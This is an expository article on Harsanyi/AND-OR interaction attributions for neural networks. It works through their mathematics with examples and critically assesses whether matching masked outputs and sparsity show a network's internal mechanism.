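# Whether input-output interaction patterns reveal a neural network's internal mechanism

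## Input-output interactions and internal mechanisms

An interaction is a number representing the part of a neural network's output attributed to several parts of the input acting together. Researchers compute it without looking inside the network. They hide some parts of an input, run the network, record the output, and repeat with other parts hidden. The version discussed here comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose papers describe these numbers as patterns that a network "encodes".

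The group's stock example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy", given to a network that classifies sentences by sentiment. In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) mask "take", "it" and "easy" in turn. Together, the three words mean "calm down", which makes the score more positive. Masking any one of them removes this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the complete phrase raises the score by 2 and no incomplete version changes it. The method then assigns an effect of 2 to the set {take, it, easy}, and Li and Zhang would say that the network encodes an AND relationship between the three words.

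Nobody looked inside the network for a part that switches on when the phrase is complete, so this does not establish that one exists. The classifier may contain such a part, it may spread the job over hundreds of parts, or it may merely respond as if it recognized the phrase. To distinguish these possibilities, we need terms for what a network contains.

### Networks and masking

A neural network is a function assembled from many simple steps. Each word of the sentence enters as a list of numbers, its embedding, and the numbers pass through a series of layers. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and their units are called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed coefficients, the weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$:

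$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_mx_m + b)$$

A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result $a$ is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input.

The last layer produces a score for each possible answer, called a logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. Computing interactions requires a single output number, for which Zhang's group usually takes the log odds of one chosen answer, $v = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the answer's probability. Log odds are 0 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 2.2 when $p$ is 0.9, and they have no upper limit, which makes them convenient for adding up effects. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a language model, a network that predicts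 the next word of a text. When the words "strong" and "spatial" are both present, they add 0.87 to the log odds of the next word being "variation", which multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

A network needs a complete input, so researchers mask a word by putting something in its place. The parts of an input that they mask or keep as a whole are called input variables, and the value that replaces a masked variable is its baseline value. For language models, Lou and colleagues replace the word's embedding with a fixed vector meant to represent a state of no information. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, mask part of a three-dimensional point cloud by moving that part's points to the centre of the cloud. For photographs, they mask intermediate features instead of pixels. They pass the image through the first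 few layers, divide the result into 25 blocks, choose the ten with the largest average activation as input variables, and leave the other fifteen unmasked throughout. For these image networks, the method therefore can't examine what the earlier layers do.

A masked state is a version of the input that keeps some variables and sets the rest to their baseline values. An input with $n$ variables has $2^n$ masked states, which is 64 for the six-word sentence and 1,024 for ten image blocks. The masked-output table of an input lists the network's output on each of its masked states. Each AND interaction is a sum of entries from this table with alternating signs, so it depends on the network only through these outputs.

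### Explaining behavior and explaining mechanism

Researchers who examine a network's internals may look for features or circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a negation in a sentence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviews evidence that single neurons often respond to several kinds of feature. Many researchers therefore treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, a particular weighted mix of neurons, rather than as a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a given task.

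An experimenter can check whether a component matters by overwriting its activation while the network is running and observing the output. In an interchange intervention, the new activation comes from a run on a different input. With our classifier, one could run "sit down and take it outside", copy the activations of a suspected idiom detector, and paste them into the run on "sit down and take it easy". If the detector's original activations represent the idiom, replacing them should remove the idiom's positive effect on the output, even though the input still contains every word.

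Sharkey and colleagues distinguish these two traditions of explanation by their guiding questions. Masking and related methods grew out of efforts to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability describes a model's parts and what they do in order to explain how it solves a general class of problems. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies at least four uses of the word "mechanistic". The strictest requires a causal account that runs through the network's intermediate representations, and explicitly excludes tests that only pair inputs with outputs. Interactions meet the causal part of this standard, since masking is a real intervention, but not the rest, since the intervention is on the input. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) states explicitly that it studies the mathematical causality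 between a network's input and its output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) compares the input-output tradition to behaviorism in psychology and the mechanistic tradition to the study of mental representation, and argues that the two are complementary. Problems arise when someone mistakes a result of one kind for a result of the other.

### Four levels of description

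Davies and Khakzar borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels: what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and how a physical or software medium implements them. When studying interactions, it helps to divide the first level in two, because a table of a network's outputs on masked inputs covers only a small part of what the network computes.

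| Level | What a complete description gives | In the sentence classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested outputs | The output on each of a limited set of inputs | 64 scores, one for each masked state of "sit down and take it easy" |
| Whole function | The output on every possible input | The score of any sentence at all |
| Mechanism | The internal steps, the parts that perform them, and how these affect one another | Perhaps a stage that recognizes the idiom and passes the result on |
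| Weights | Every coefficient in the network | A very long list of numbers |

The weights, together with the network's layout, determine everything above them in the table, but no row determines the one below it. The 64 scores don't determine how the classifier treats "take it outside", which is not among the masked states. The whole function, in turn, doesn't determine the mechanism. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect, whereas people might solve such sums with simple carries. Both methods would produce the same table of correct sums. The mechanism doesn't determine the weights either, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the calculation.

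Having a network's weights is also far from knowing its mechanism. Davies and Khakzar point out that, without further interpretation, we can only say that the embeddings are the representations and the computation from input to output is the algorithm, which is true but tells us almost nothing.

Interactions belong to the top row. The complete list of AND interactions for one sentence contains the same information as the sentence's 64 scores, in a different form. Any conclusion about the mechanism therefore requires either an extra assumption about how networks work or a measurement inside this network.

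### The two questions

*Does an interaction correspond to an internal computation?* Suppose the method attributes a sizeable effect to a set of input variables for one input to a network. While processing that input, does the network perform a step whose result depends on all of those variables being present, and does the attributed effect reach the output through that step?

*Can networks with different mechanisms have the same interactions?* This question concerns two networks with the same input variables and baseline values but different internal steps. Their interactions might all match for only one input or, more strictly, for every input. Two networks are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, including masked ones, and in that case all their interactions must match.

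The answer to the second question affects the answer to the first. If a network with an idiom detector and a network without one can have identical interactions, then no interaction, however large, shows that a network has an idiom detector.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a clear example from outside the work on masking. It describes a recurrent network, in which signals feed back among four noisy units, and a feed-forward chain, in which signals travel only one way. Both follow the same input-output law at the moment the response is read, so no number of trials that set the input and read that response can distinguish them. Recording from a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units gives the same odds after about four. The paper studies a different property, how far a system integrates information,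 but the same difficulty applies to any method that uses only outputs.

Li and Zhang raise a doubt close to the first question in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023). They warn that an interaction could be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output that makes the sums correct without representing anything the network has learned. They test whether interactions are few, recur across inputs and networks, and consistently favour the same category. These are reasonable criteria for a learned concept, but a pattern could meet all of them without showing which internal steps produce it.

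### What "correspond" can mean

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for an interaction to "correspond" to something in a network. The word has at least three senses, some much stronger than others.

In the *single-unit* sense, one neuron computes the combination. It is active when all the variables in the set are present and inactive when any of them is masked. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) presents an architecture of this kind, with a theorem that masking any input variable in the receptive field of one of its special neurons (the set of variables that feeds it) brings that neuron's output to zero. In such a network, an interaction can be located in a specific neuron. Ordinary training does not guarantee this.

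In the *joint* sense, several units compute the combination together, and none computes it alone. For example, one neuron might add 2 to the score whenever "take" is present, while another subtracts 2 whenever "take" appears without both of its companions. Neither neuron detects the phrase, but their contributions sum to 2 when the phrase is complete and 0 otherwise. This sense fits Davies and Khakzar's description of distributed representation, in which many neurons share the encoding of a feature. The size of the group must be limited, because if the group could be the entire network, every interaction would qualify and the claim would be trivial.

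In the *whole-function* sense, the combination is a property of the map from inputs to outputs, and no particular part has to compute it. The group commits to this sense when it writes carefully. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) read a non-zero AND interaction as showing that the entire function "must equivalently encode" an AND relationship, and they add that no explicit neuron models it. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues distinguish their work from mechanistic interpretability by attributing the interactions to the whole network rather than to specific neurons. They also grant that AND and OR interactions (the latter cover cases where any one variable of a set is enough) are not the only possible representation of a network's inference patterns, and that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network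 computes.

The proponents do not claim to have found a phrase neuron, so it would be unfair to fault them for not producing one. They do call interactions the "primitive inference patterns" of a network, because a few of them reproduce its output on every masked state. "Inference pattern" sounds like a description of how the network gets to its answer. Matching the outputs alone can't support that reading, because the same interactions would match anything that gives the same scores to the same masked sentences, including a printed list of the 64 answers.

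### From coalitions to words

The mathematics of interactions comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who can form coalitions might divide what they earn. John Harsanyi introduced the dividend in 1959 and developed it further in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963). In his model, as the game theorist Besner describes it, each player belongs at the same time to every possible coalition that contains him, and each coalition guarantees a payment, called its dividend. The dividend is what a coalition earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it. If one player can earn 1 alone, another can earn 2 alone, and the pair can earn 5 together, the pair's dividend is 2.

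When this is applied to a network, the players are the input variables, and a coalition's worth is the network's output when only the variables in that coalition are unmasked. Zhang's group first worked with the Shapley value, which splits each coalition's dividend equally among its members. *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) used it to measure interactions between words in BERT and other language networks. In their 2021 paper, Ren and colleagues then computed the dividends themselves for networks trained on sentences, images and tabular data, including sentiment classifiers like the one in the opening example. By 2024 the group counted more than 30 papers in the resulting theory, and its 2026 experiments include language models with 14 billion parameters.

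## How interactions are computed from masked inputs

An AND interaction compares the network's output on a group of variables with its outputs on all the smaller groups inside it. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ input variables, $S$ for the group of interest, and $|S|$ for the number of variables in $S$. For any subset $T$, $x_T$ is the masked state that keeps only the variables in $T$, and $v(x_T)$ is the network's output on it. The effect of $S$ is

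$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(x_T)$$

In words: go through every subset $T$ of $S$, from the empty set $\emptyset$ up to $S$ itself, and look up the output with only $T$ unmasked. Give that output a plus sign if $T$ leaves out an even number of the members of $S$, and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. Then add everything up. For the smallest groups this gives

$$I(\emptyset)=v(x_\emptyset),\qquad I(\{1\})=v(x_{\{1\}})-v(x_\emptyset)$$

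$$I(\{1,2\})=v(x_{\{1,2\}})-v(x_{\{1\}})-v(x_{\{2\}})+v(x_\emptyset)$$

The final $+v(x_\emptyset)$ adds back the network's output when every variable is masked. Each single-variable output already includes this amount, so subtracting both removes it one time too many.

For "sit down and take it easy", eight of the 64 masked states contain the complete phrase "take it easy" and get a score of 2, while the other 56 get 0. The formula then gives the expected result of 2 for {take, it, easy} and 0 for every other set of words, which is why Zhang's group calls the effect an AND interaction.

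Papers differ in how they treat the fully masked input. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) first subtracts $v(x_\emptyset)$ from every output, so that $I(\emptyset)=0$, and keeps the constant as a separate term. This changes no other interaction effect, because the alternating signs in the sum cancel any constant.

### Two worked examples

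For example, suppose a network with two input bits computes exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise. If the input is (1, 1) and the baseline value of each bit is 0, the four masked states are the four possible inputs.

| Bits kept | Input to the network | Output | AND effect of that set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| first | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| second | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
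| both | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2 |

Each bit alone raises the output by 1, so the two single effects add up to 2 when both bits are present. The actual output is 0, so the pair's effect is the difference, −2. These three effects are the coefficients of the function written as a polynomial, $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$. The label "AND" therefore means that the −2 enters the sum only when both bits are present, but it doesn't describe how the network computes the output of 0.

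Now suppose a sentiment classifier reads "not very good" and gives the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Words kept | Output | AND effect of that set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 |
| not | 0 | −1 |
| very | 1 | 0 |
| good | 4 | 3 |
| not, very | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −1 | −4 |
| very, good | 6 | 2 |
| not, very, good | 0 | −1 |

"Good" adds 3. "Very" does nothing by itself but adds 2 next to "good", and "not" combined with "good" takes away 4. The effect of all three words takes the whole table to compute:

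$$0-0-(-1)-6+0+1+4-1=-1$$

A more intuitive way to get the same −1 is to compare the interaction between "very" and "good" with "not" masked and with it present. The interaction is 2 when "not" is masked and $0-0-(-1)+0=1$ when it is present, so "not" weakens the interaction by 1. In general, the effect of a group that includes a variable $i$ equals the effect of the group without $i$ when $i$ is always present, minus that effect when $i$ is always masked. A third-order interaction is therefore a change in a second-order interaction, and the same holds at each higher order, which is part of why high-order effects are hard to put into words.

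### Why the effects add up to the output

Adding the effects of all groups inside a masked state gives back the network's output on that state. For "very good", the relevant effects are 1, 0, 3 and 2, which sum to 6. This is universal matching, and for AND interactions it reads

$$v(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}I(T)\qquad\text{for every } S\subseteq N$$

The proof uses Möbius inversion, a standard way of undoing sums over subsets. On the right-hand side, replace each effect by its definition, using $R$ for the subsets of $T$:

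$$\sum_{T\subseteq S}\Bigl(\,\sum_{R\subseteq T}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}\,v(x_R)\Bigr)$$

The same output $v(x_R)$ appears many times in this double sum, once for every $T$ that contains $R$ and lies inside $S$. Collecting those appearances gives

$$\sum_{R\subseteq S}v(x_R)\sum_{R\subseteq T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}$$

It remains to work out the inner sum. Let $k=|S|-|R|$ be the number of variables in $S$ but not in $R$. Every $T$ consists of $R$ plus some $m$ of these $k$ variables, and there are $\binom{k}{m}$ ways to choose them, so

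$$\sum_{R\subseteq T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|T|-|R|}=\sum_{m=0}^{k}\binom{k}{m}(-1)^m=(1-1)^k$$

If $k$ is at least 1, this is 0. We can also see this by picking one of the leftover variables and pairing each $T$ that lacks it with the same set plus that variable. The two terms have opposite signs and cancel. If $k=0$, then $R=S$ and the only term is 1. So only $v(x_S)$ remains, which completes the proof.

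No other set of numbers has this property. The effect of $\emptyset$ must equal $v(x_\emptyset)$ to match the output on the fully masked state. The outputs with one variable unmasked then determine the single-variable effects, the outputs with two unmasked determine the pairwise effects, and so on for larger groups.

So the AND interactions and the masked-output table contain the same information. Each consists of $2^n$ numbers. We can compute the interaction effects from the table using the definition, and recover the table by adding effects. Two networks therefore have the same AND interactions for an input if and only if they have the same masked-output table for it.

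The proof also holds for any function $v$, whether or not it comes from a neural network. If we filled in the output column for "not very good" with random numbers, the eight resulting effects would still reproduce all eight rows. Universal matching with the complete list of effects is therefore no evidence about how a network works, although a match with only a handful of effects would be surprising and informative. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about other explanation methods in their 2024 paper on training dynamics, where they argue that a simple model that matches a network's outputs may still use different inference patterns.

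For smooth networks, there is another way to see what an effect contains. If the network equals its Taylor series around the baseline, Ren, Gao and colleagues show that $I(S)$ is the sum of all the terms that involve every variable in $S$ and no others. Take $v=3x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2^2$ with the input (1, 2) and baseline 0. The effect of the first variable is 3, the second has none, and the pair has an effect of 6. That 6 combines 2 from the term $x_1x_2$ with 4 from $x_1x_2^2$, and the four masked outputs can't tell us that there were two terms. (Networks built from ReLUs lack the higher derivatives that this requires, so the paper substitutes finite differences.)

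### OR interactions

AND interactions can describe any table, but they make some simple behavior look complicated. Li and Zhang give the example "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Suppose that either "boring" or "disappointing" lowers the score by 2, and that having both lowers it no further. The AND effects are then −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, even though both words are negative. With ten words that behave this way, all 1,023 non-empty groups of those words have a non-zero AND effect, with signs that alternate with group size.

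An OR interaction captures this with one number. Its effect enters the sum when at least one variable of the set is present, and vanishes only when all of them are masked. The formula resembles the one for AND interactions:

$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v_{\text{or}}(x_{N\setminus T})$$

Here $N\setminus T$ means all variables except those in $T$, and $v_{\text{or}}$ is the part of the output that OR interactions are meant to explain. The AND formula starts from a fully masked input and unmasks the members of $S$ in every combination. The OR formula starts from the unmasked input and masks them in every combination. For a single variable, $I_{\text{or}}(\{i\})$ is the drop in $v_{\text{or}}$ when we mask only variable $i$.

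OR interactions have their own version of universal matching. If $v_{\text{or}}(x_\emptyset)=0$, then

$$v_{\text{or}}(x_S)=\sum_{T\cap S\neq\emptyset}I_{\text{or}}(T)$$

where the sum runs over all sets $T$ that share at least one variable with $S$. The published proofs go through four cases, but there is a shortcut based on an observation by Ren and colleagues: an OR interaction is an AND interaction with "masked" and "present" swapped. Define $w(T)=v_{\text{or}}(x_{N\setminus T})$, the output when $T$ is the set of *masked* variables. For any non-empty set, $I_{\text{or}}$ is then minus the AND effect computed from $w$. By the result already proved, $v_{\text{or}}(x_S)$ is the sum of the AND effects of $w$ over all sets inside $N\setminus S$, and $v_{\text{or}}(x_\emptyset)$, which is 0, is their sum over all sets. Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves minus the effects of exactly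 those sets that contain a member of $S$.

Li and Zhang originally allowed the OR part its own constant. Later papers, up to *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), set $v_{\text{or}}(x_\emptyset)=0$, which assigns all of the output on the fully masked input to the AND part.

### Dividing the output between AND and OR

Either type of interaction could describe the entire table by itself. In practice, Zhang's group divides each masked output into two parts and explains one with AND interactions and the other with OR interactions:

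$$v_{\text{and}}(x_T)=\tfrac12 v(x_T)+\gamma_T,\qquad v_{\text{or}}(x_T)=\tfrac12 v(x_T)-\gamma_T$$

The two parts always sum to $v(x_T)$, so matching holds whatever the values of $\gamma_T$, apart from the one value that the convention for the empty state fixes. There is one $\gamma_T$ for each masked state, and something has to determine them all. The group chooses the values that minimize the total absolute effect:

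$$\min_{\{\gamma_T\}}\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|\bigr)$$

The lasso, a regression method, uses the same kind of objective. Penalizing absolute values tends to set many of them to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of nonzero values. The papers describe the $\gamma_T$ as "learned", but the network's weights stay fixed while an optimizer adjusts the split to suit one input's table.

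Exclusive-or shows how much this can change. With AND interactions only, the effects were 1, 1 and −2, for a total absolute effect of 4. With OR interactions only, they are −1, −1 and 2, again a total of 4. The minimization finds something shorter, an OR interaction of +1 and an AND interaction of −1 between the two bits:

| Bits kept | Output | $\gamma_T$ | AND part | OR part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
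| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 1 | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| second | 1 | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The total is now 2, and the result matches how a person might define exclusive-or, as "at least one, but not both". But this description depends on a preference for small totals, and only the four numbers it was applied to came from the network. There are roughly twice as many AND and OR effects as outputs to match, so many other lists of effects would fit the same table, and sometimes several tie for the smallest total.

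### Allowing a small error

Exact matching has a practical drawback because small irregularities in the outputs accumulate in high-order effects, which are sums of very many outputs. Suppose each output carries an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A tenth-order effect combines 1,024 outputs, so its error has a standard deviation of $0.01\times\sqrt{1024}=0.32$, which could easily be mistaken for a real pattern.

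The group therefore allows the fit to miss each output by a little. Li and Zhang suggested a limit of 5% of the difference between the outputs on the complete and the fully masked input, and Ren and colleagues later used 2%. Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on symbolic patterns, drop the explicit split and solve for the effects directly:

$$\min\ \sum_{S\subseteq N}\bigl(|I_{\text{and}}(S)|+|I_{\text{or}}(S)|\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |h(x_T)-v(x_T)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } T\subseteq N$$

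Here $h(x_T)$ is the sum of the AND effects whose variables are all present in the masked state $x_T$ and the OR effects with at least one variable present. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is 2% of the average difference between complete and fully masked outputs across inputs. If unmasking everything changes the log odds by 5 on average, $h$ has to match every masked output to within 0.1.

Suppose a model outputs 0 when two variables are both masked, 1 when either is present alone, and 2.03 when both are present. An exact AND fit needs a pair effect of 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.04, the pair effect can disappear, because the two single effects of 1 already come close enough. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of bound on language models and reports matching errors concentrated around zero, which is the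 result the constraint is meant to enforce.

With a tolerance, tables and effects no longer correspond one to one. Slightly different tables can give the same list of effects, and a list determines each output only to within $\varepsilon$. The fit still uses only masked outputs and settings that the researchers chose, so it adds no information from inside the network.

The last step discards small effects, and those that remain are the salient interactions. The threshold varies between papers, so their counts of salient interactions are not directly comparable. Ren, Gao and colleagues kept effects larger than 5% of the largest effect, Ren and colleagues used 3% of the average output difference, and the 2026 paper reuses $\varepsilon$.

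### Sums of networks and the Shapley value

The AND formula only adds and subtracts outputs, so AND interactions are linear. If a function is the sum of two others, its interactions are the sums of theirs:

$$I_{f+g}(S)=I_f(S)+I_g(S)$$

This helps relate interactions to a network's parts. Suppose that a classifier adds the contributions of two branches to produce a logit. If the set {not, good} has an effect of −7 in one branch and +3 in the other, it has an effect of −4 in the logit. But the −4 alone isn't enough to infer that there were two branches, or that their effects had opposite signs. If the output is instead the log odds of one answer among more than two, it is not simply the sum of the branches' contributions to that answer's logit, so the branches' effects don't add up as simply.

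Linearity carries over to AND-OR interactions only if the combined network's $\gamma_T$ terms equal the sum of the separate networks' terms, and minimizing separately for each network doesn't guarantee this. If we add to the exclusive-or network a second network that subtracts 1 for each bit present, the combined outputs are 0, 0, 0 and −2, and the shortest description is a single AND interaction of −2. But if we fit the networks separately, we can get an OR interaction of +1 and an AND interaction of −1 for the first, and an effect of −1 for each bit for the second. The absolute values of these four effects sum to 4, while the combined network needs only one effect, with an absolute value of 2.

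AND interactions also determine the Shapley value of each variable, which is the sum of its equal shares in the interactions it belongs to:

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

In the three-word example, "good" has a Shapley value of $3-\frac42+\frac22-\frac13\approx1.67$. For exclusive-or, each bit has a Shapley value of $1-\frac22=0$, even though flipping either bit changes the output. The interactions keep this information, but the Shapley values lose it because they compress $2^n$ effects into $n$ numbers.

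### The cost

Filling in the table takes one network run per masked state, so the number of runs doubles with every added variable. Ten variables take 1,024 runs per input, twenty take about a million, and a hundred would take about $10^{30}$, so most studies use about ten. In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues use ten blocks per image, ten words or phrases per prompt, and nine regions per point cloud. To include all 25 blocks of an image in a related measurement, they merged neighboring blocks until 13 remained, because they considered the roughly 33 million masked states intractable.

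Because of this limit, only a few words or phrases from a 200-word prompt can be chosen as input variables, and no interaction can involve a word outside that selection. If two words form one variable, any interaction between them can't be separated from that variable's own effect.

Larger inputs require an assumption, usually that only a few effects are large. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use it to handle about a thousand input variables, where earlier interaction methods stopped at around twenty. Their interactions are not Harsanyi dividends, however. They describe the table with a Fourier transform, in which each coefficient $F(T)$ enters with a plus or minus sign depending on whether an even or odd number of the variables in $T$ is present:

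$$v(x_S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T)$$

For exclusive-or, this gives ½ for the empty set, −½ for the pair, and 0 for each single bit. These numbers encode the same four outputs as the Harsanyi dividends 1, 1 and −2. Kang and colleagues chose this description because errors don't build up in it as they do in the dividends. They report that an earlier sparse method based on the dividends fails in practice for that reason. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues nevertheless cite a sparse method of that kind, along with SPEX, as a way to avoid the exponential computation.

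SPEX selects its masked states with a design borrowed from error-correcting codes. The design mixes the coefficients into groups, and because few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient. Additional masked states then flip that coefficient's sign in a pattern that reveals which variables belong to it. With 100 input variables and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The ProxySPEX method needs about a tenth as many. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues noticed that when a large set of variables has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. Decision trees pick up such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX first fits trees to a sample of masked outputs and then reads the interactions off the trees.

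Neither team can check its result against the whole table, so both test on randomly chosen masked states and report how much of the variation their methods predict. Universal matching is guaranteed by algebra for ten variables but can only be estimated for a thousand. Butler and colleagues see identifying which combinations of inputs matter as a precursor and complement to mechanistic interpretability.

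## The case for treating interactions as a network's inference patterns

The group's argument for reading interactions as more than bookkeeping is spread over several papers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The interactions of an input reproduce the network's output on every masked state of that input.
2. Only a few interactions are salient, and a short list of them is enough to match the outputs closely.
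3. Many of the same interactions appear on other inputs, where they consistently count for or against the same class.
4. Therefore, interactions are primitive inference patterns that the network encodes.

Zhang and colleagues draw the conclusion from the first two premises and add the third as support. In their 2024 paper on training dynamics, Ren and colleagues treat recurrence and consistency as separate properties, and say that the two, together with matching and sparsity, guarantee a faithful explanation. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025) goes further and discusses whether interactions can serve as a first-principles explanation of a network.

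### Matching every masked output

Universal matching holds for any function, as the previous section showed, so it can't identify a mechanism. Ren and colleagues computed interactions for untrained networks with random weights and found mostly medium-order effects, which they regard as noise. Those effects add up to the untrained network's outputs just as well as a trained network's effects add up to its outputs.

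Some of the group's statements still base the conclusion on this premise. In *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk on the group's findings, Deng says that each interaction can serve as an "elementary inference pattern" because the output can be decomposed into interactions. By the same reasoning, every term in any exact decomposition could serve as one, including the Fourier coefficients that SPEX estimates. Deng also grants that the faithfulness of explanations is hard to guarantee, because there is no ground truth to compare them with.

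### How few interactions it takes

The second premise has more content. With ten input variables there are 2,048 possible AND and OR effects. Zhang and colleagues found that only 10.2 to 79.1 of them were salient on average, depending on the model. They tested VGG and ResNet image classifiers, language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and PointNet, a classifier of three-dimensional point clouds. (PointNet had nine input variables, and so 1,024 possible effects.)

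They then kept only the 100 largest effects for each input, added a constant to correct the average, and compared the sums with the network's outputs on all masked states. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, was 0.997, where 1 is a perfect match. This leaves 0.3% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is about 5.5% of the outputs' standard deviation.

The method searches for short lists by minimizing the total absolute effect, but it can't find one for every table. No choice of 100 effects comes close to reproducing 1,024 unrelated numbers. The outputs of these networks must therefore be very regular, and the premise is informative to that extent.

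It is less clear what the regularity reveals about how the network works. The researchers computed the $R^2$ on the same masked states they used to fit the effects, so it measures how well the list summarizes the table, not how well the list predicts the network's response to a new sentence.

A complicated mechanism can also produce a short list. If a network's score is a sum of separate contributions from ten words, its table needs only ten effects and a constant, however complicated the internal steps that produce the sum. Conversely, a network that reads ten bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd could use a single internal switch that flips at every 1, but its table can be long. If the input is ten 1s and the baseline values are 0, the AND effect of a set of $k$ bits is $(-2)^{k-1}$, so all 1,023 non-empty sets have an effect, and the effect of all ten bits together is −512.

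Ren, Gao and colleagues list this task among five cases in which interactions may not be sparse. Two others are random noise in the outputs and periodic functions. They say that a similar case, in which the output depends only on whether the number of unmasked variables is odd, has "no inference patterns for classification". But a network with a flipping switch follows a definite procedure. It has no inference patterns only if the term already means a short list of AND and OR effects. In that case, the second premise is part of a definition and can't also be evidence for the conclusion.

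Zhang and colleagues also observe that the number of salient interactions stays fairly stable as models get larger. They infer that sparsity is "an intrinsic organizing principle of the network's learned logic". But the language models all performed the same kind of task with the same number of input variables, so the result fits equally well with the group's earlier view that sparsity comes from the task.

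### What the sparsity proofs assume

That earlier view comes from a proof by Ren, Gao and colleagues, which the 2026 study revises. Both versions reason from a single curve. Let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the network's average output over all masked states with exactly $m$ variables unmasked, minus its output on the fully masked input. For "not very good", with the invented scores from the previous section, the curve is 0, 0.67, 0.67, −1 as $m$ goes from 0 to 3. The two versions impose different conditions:

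| | Earlier proof | 2026 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest order | No interactions above a chosen order | No limit |
| Direction of the curve | Never falls as $m$ grows | Always rises as $m$ grows |
| Shape of the curve | $\bar u^{(m')}\ge\left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^p\bar u^{(m)}$ whenever $m'\le m$ | $\lvert\bar u^{(m+2)}-2\bar u^{(m+1)}+\bar u^{(m)}\rvert\le\frac{C}{n}$ |
| Interactions covered | AND | AND and OR |

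The limit on the order rules out little in practice. In their experiments with ten variables, Ren, Gao and colleagues set it at nine, which excludes only the interaction among all ten.

The condition on direction, monotonicity, means that the network becomes more confident on average as more of the input is revealed. "Not very good" violates it because the curve drops when the last word appears. Scoring the negative answer instead flips every sign, so the curve drops at the start and still violates the condition. In tests of three language models on 1,000 sentences, 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences satisfied the condition. The others had a larger number of salient interactions, but still fewer than 80 on average, so monotonicity isn't necessary for sparsity.

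The conditions on shape prevent sudden jumps. In the earlier proof, $p=1$ would mean that masking half the variables preserves at least half of the average gain. Ren, Gao and colleagues measured average values of $p$ between 1.11 and 1.18. The 2026 condition limits how much the gain from unmasking one more variable can change from one step to the next.

To connect the curve with interactions, let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of the AND effects of all sets of $k$ variables. If we unmask $m$ variables at random, a given set of $k$ variables is completely unmasked with probability $q_{m,k}=\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Universal matching then gives

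$$\bar u^{(m)}=q_{m,1}A^{(1)}+q_{m,2}A^{(2)}+\dots+q_{m,m}A^{(m)}$$

In the three-word example, the single-word effects sum to 2 and the pair effects to −2, so $\bar u^{(2)}=\frac23\cdot2+\frac13\cdot(-2)\approx0.67$, as before. The conditions limit how fast the curve can grow, so they also limit the sums $A^{(k)}$.

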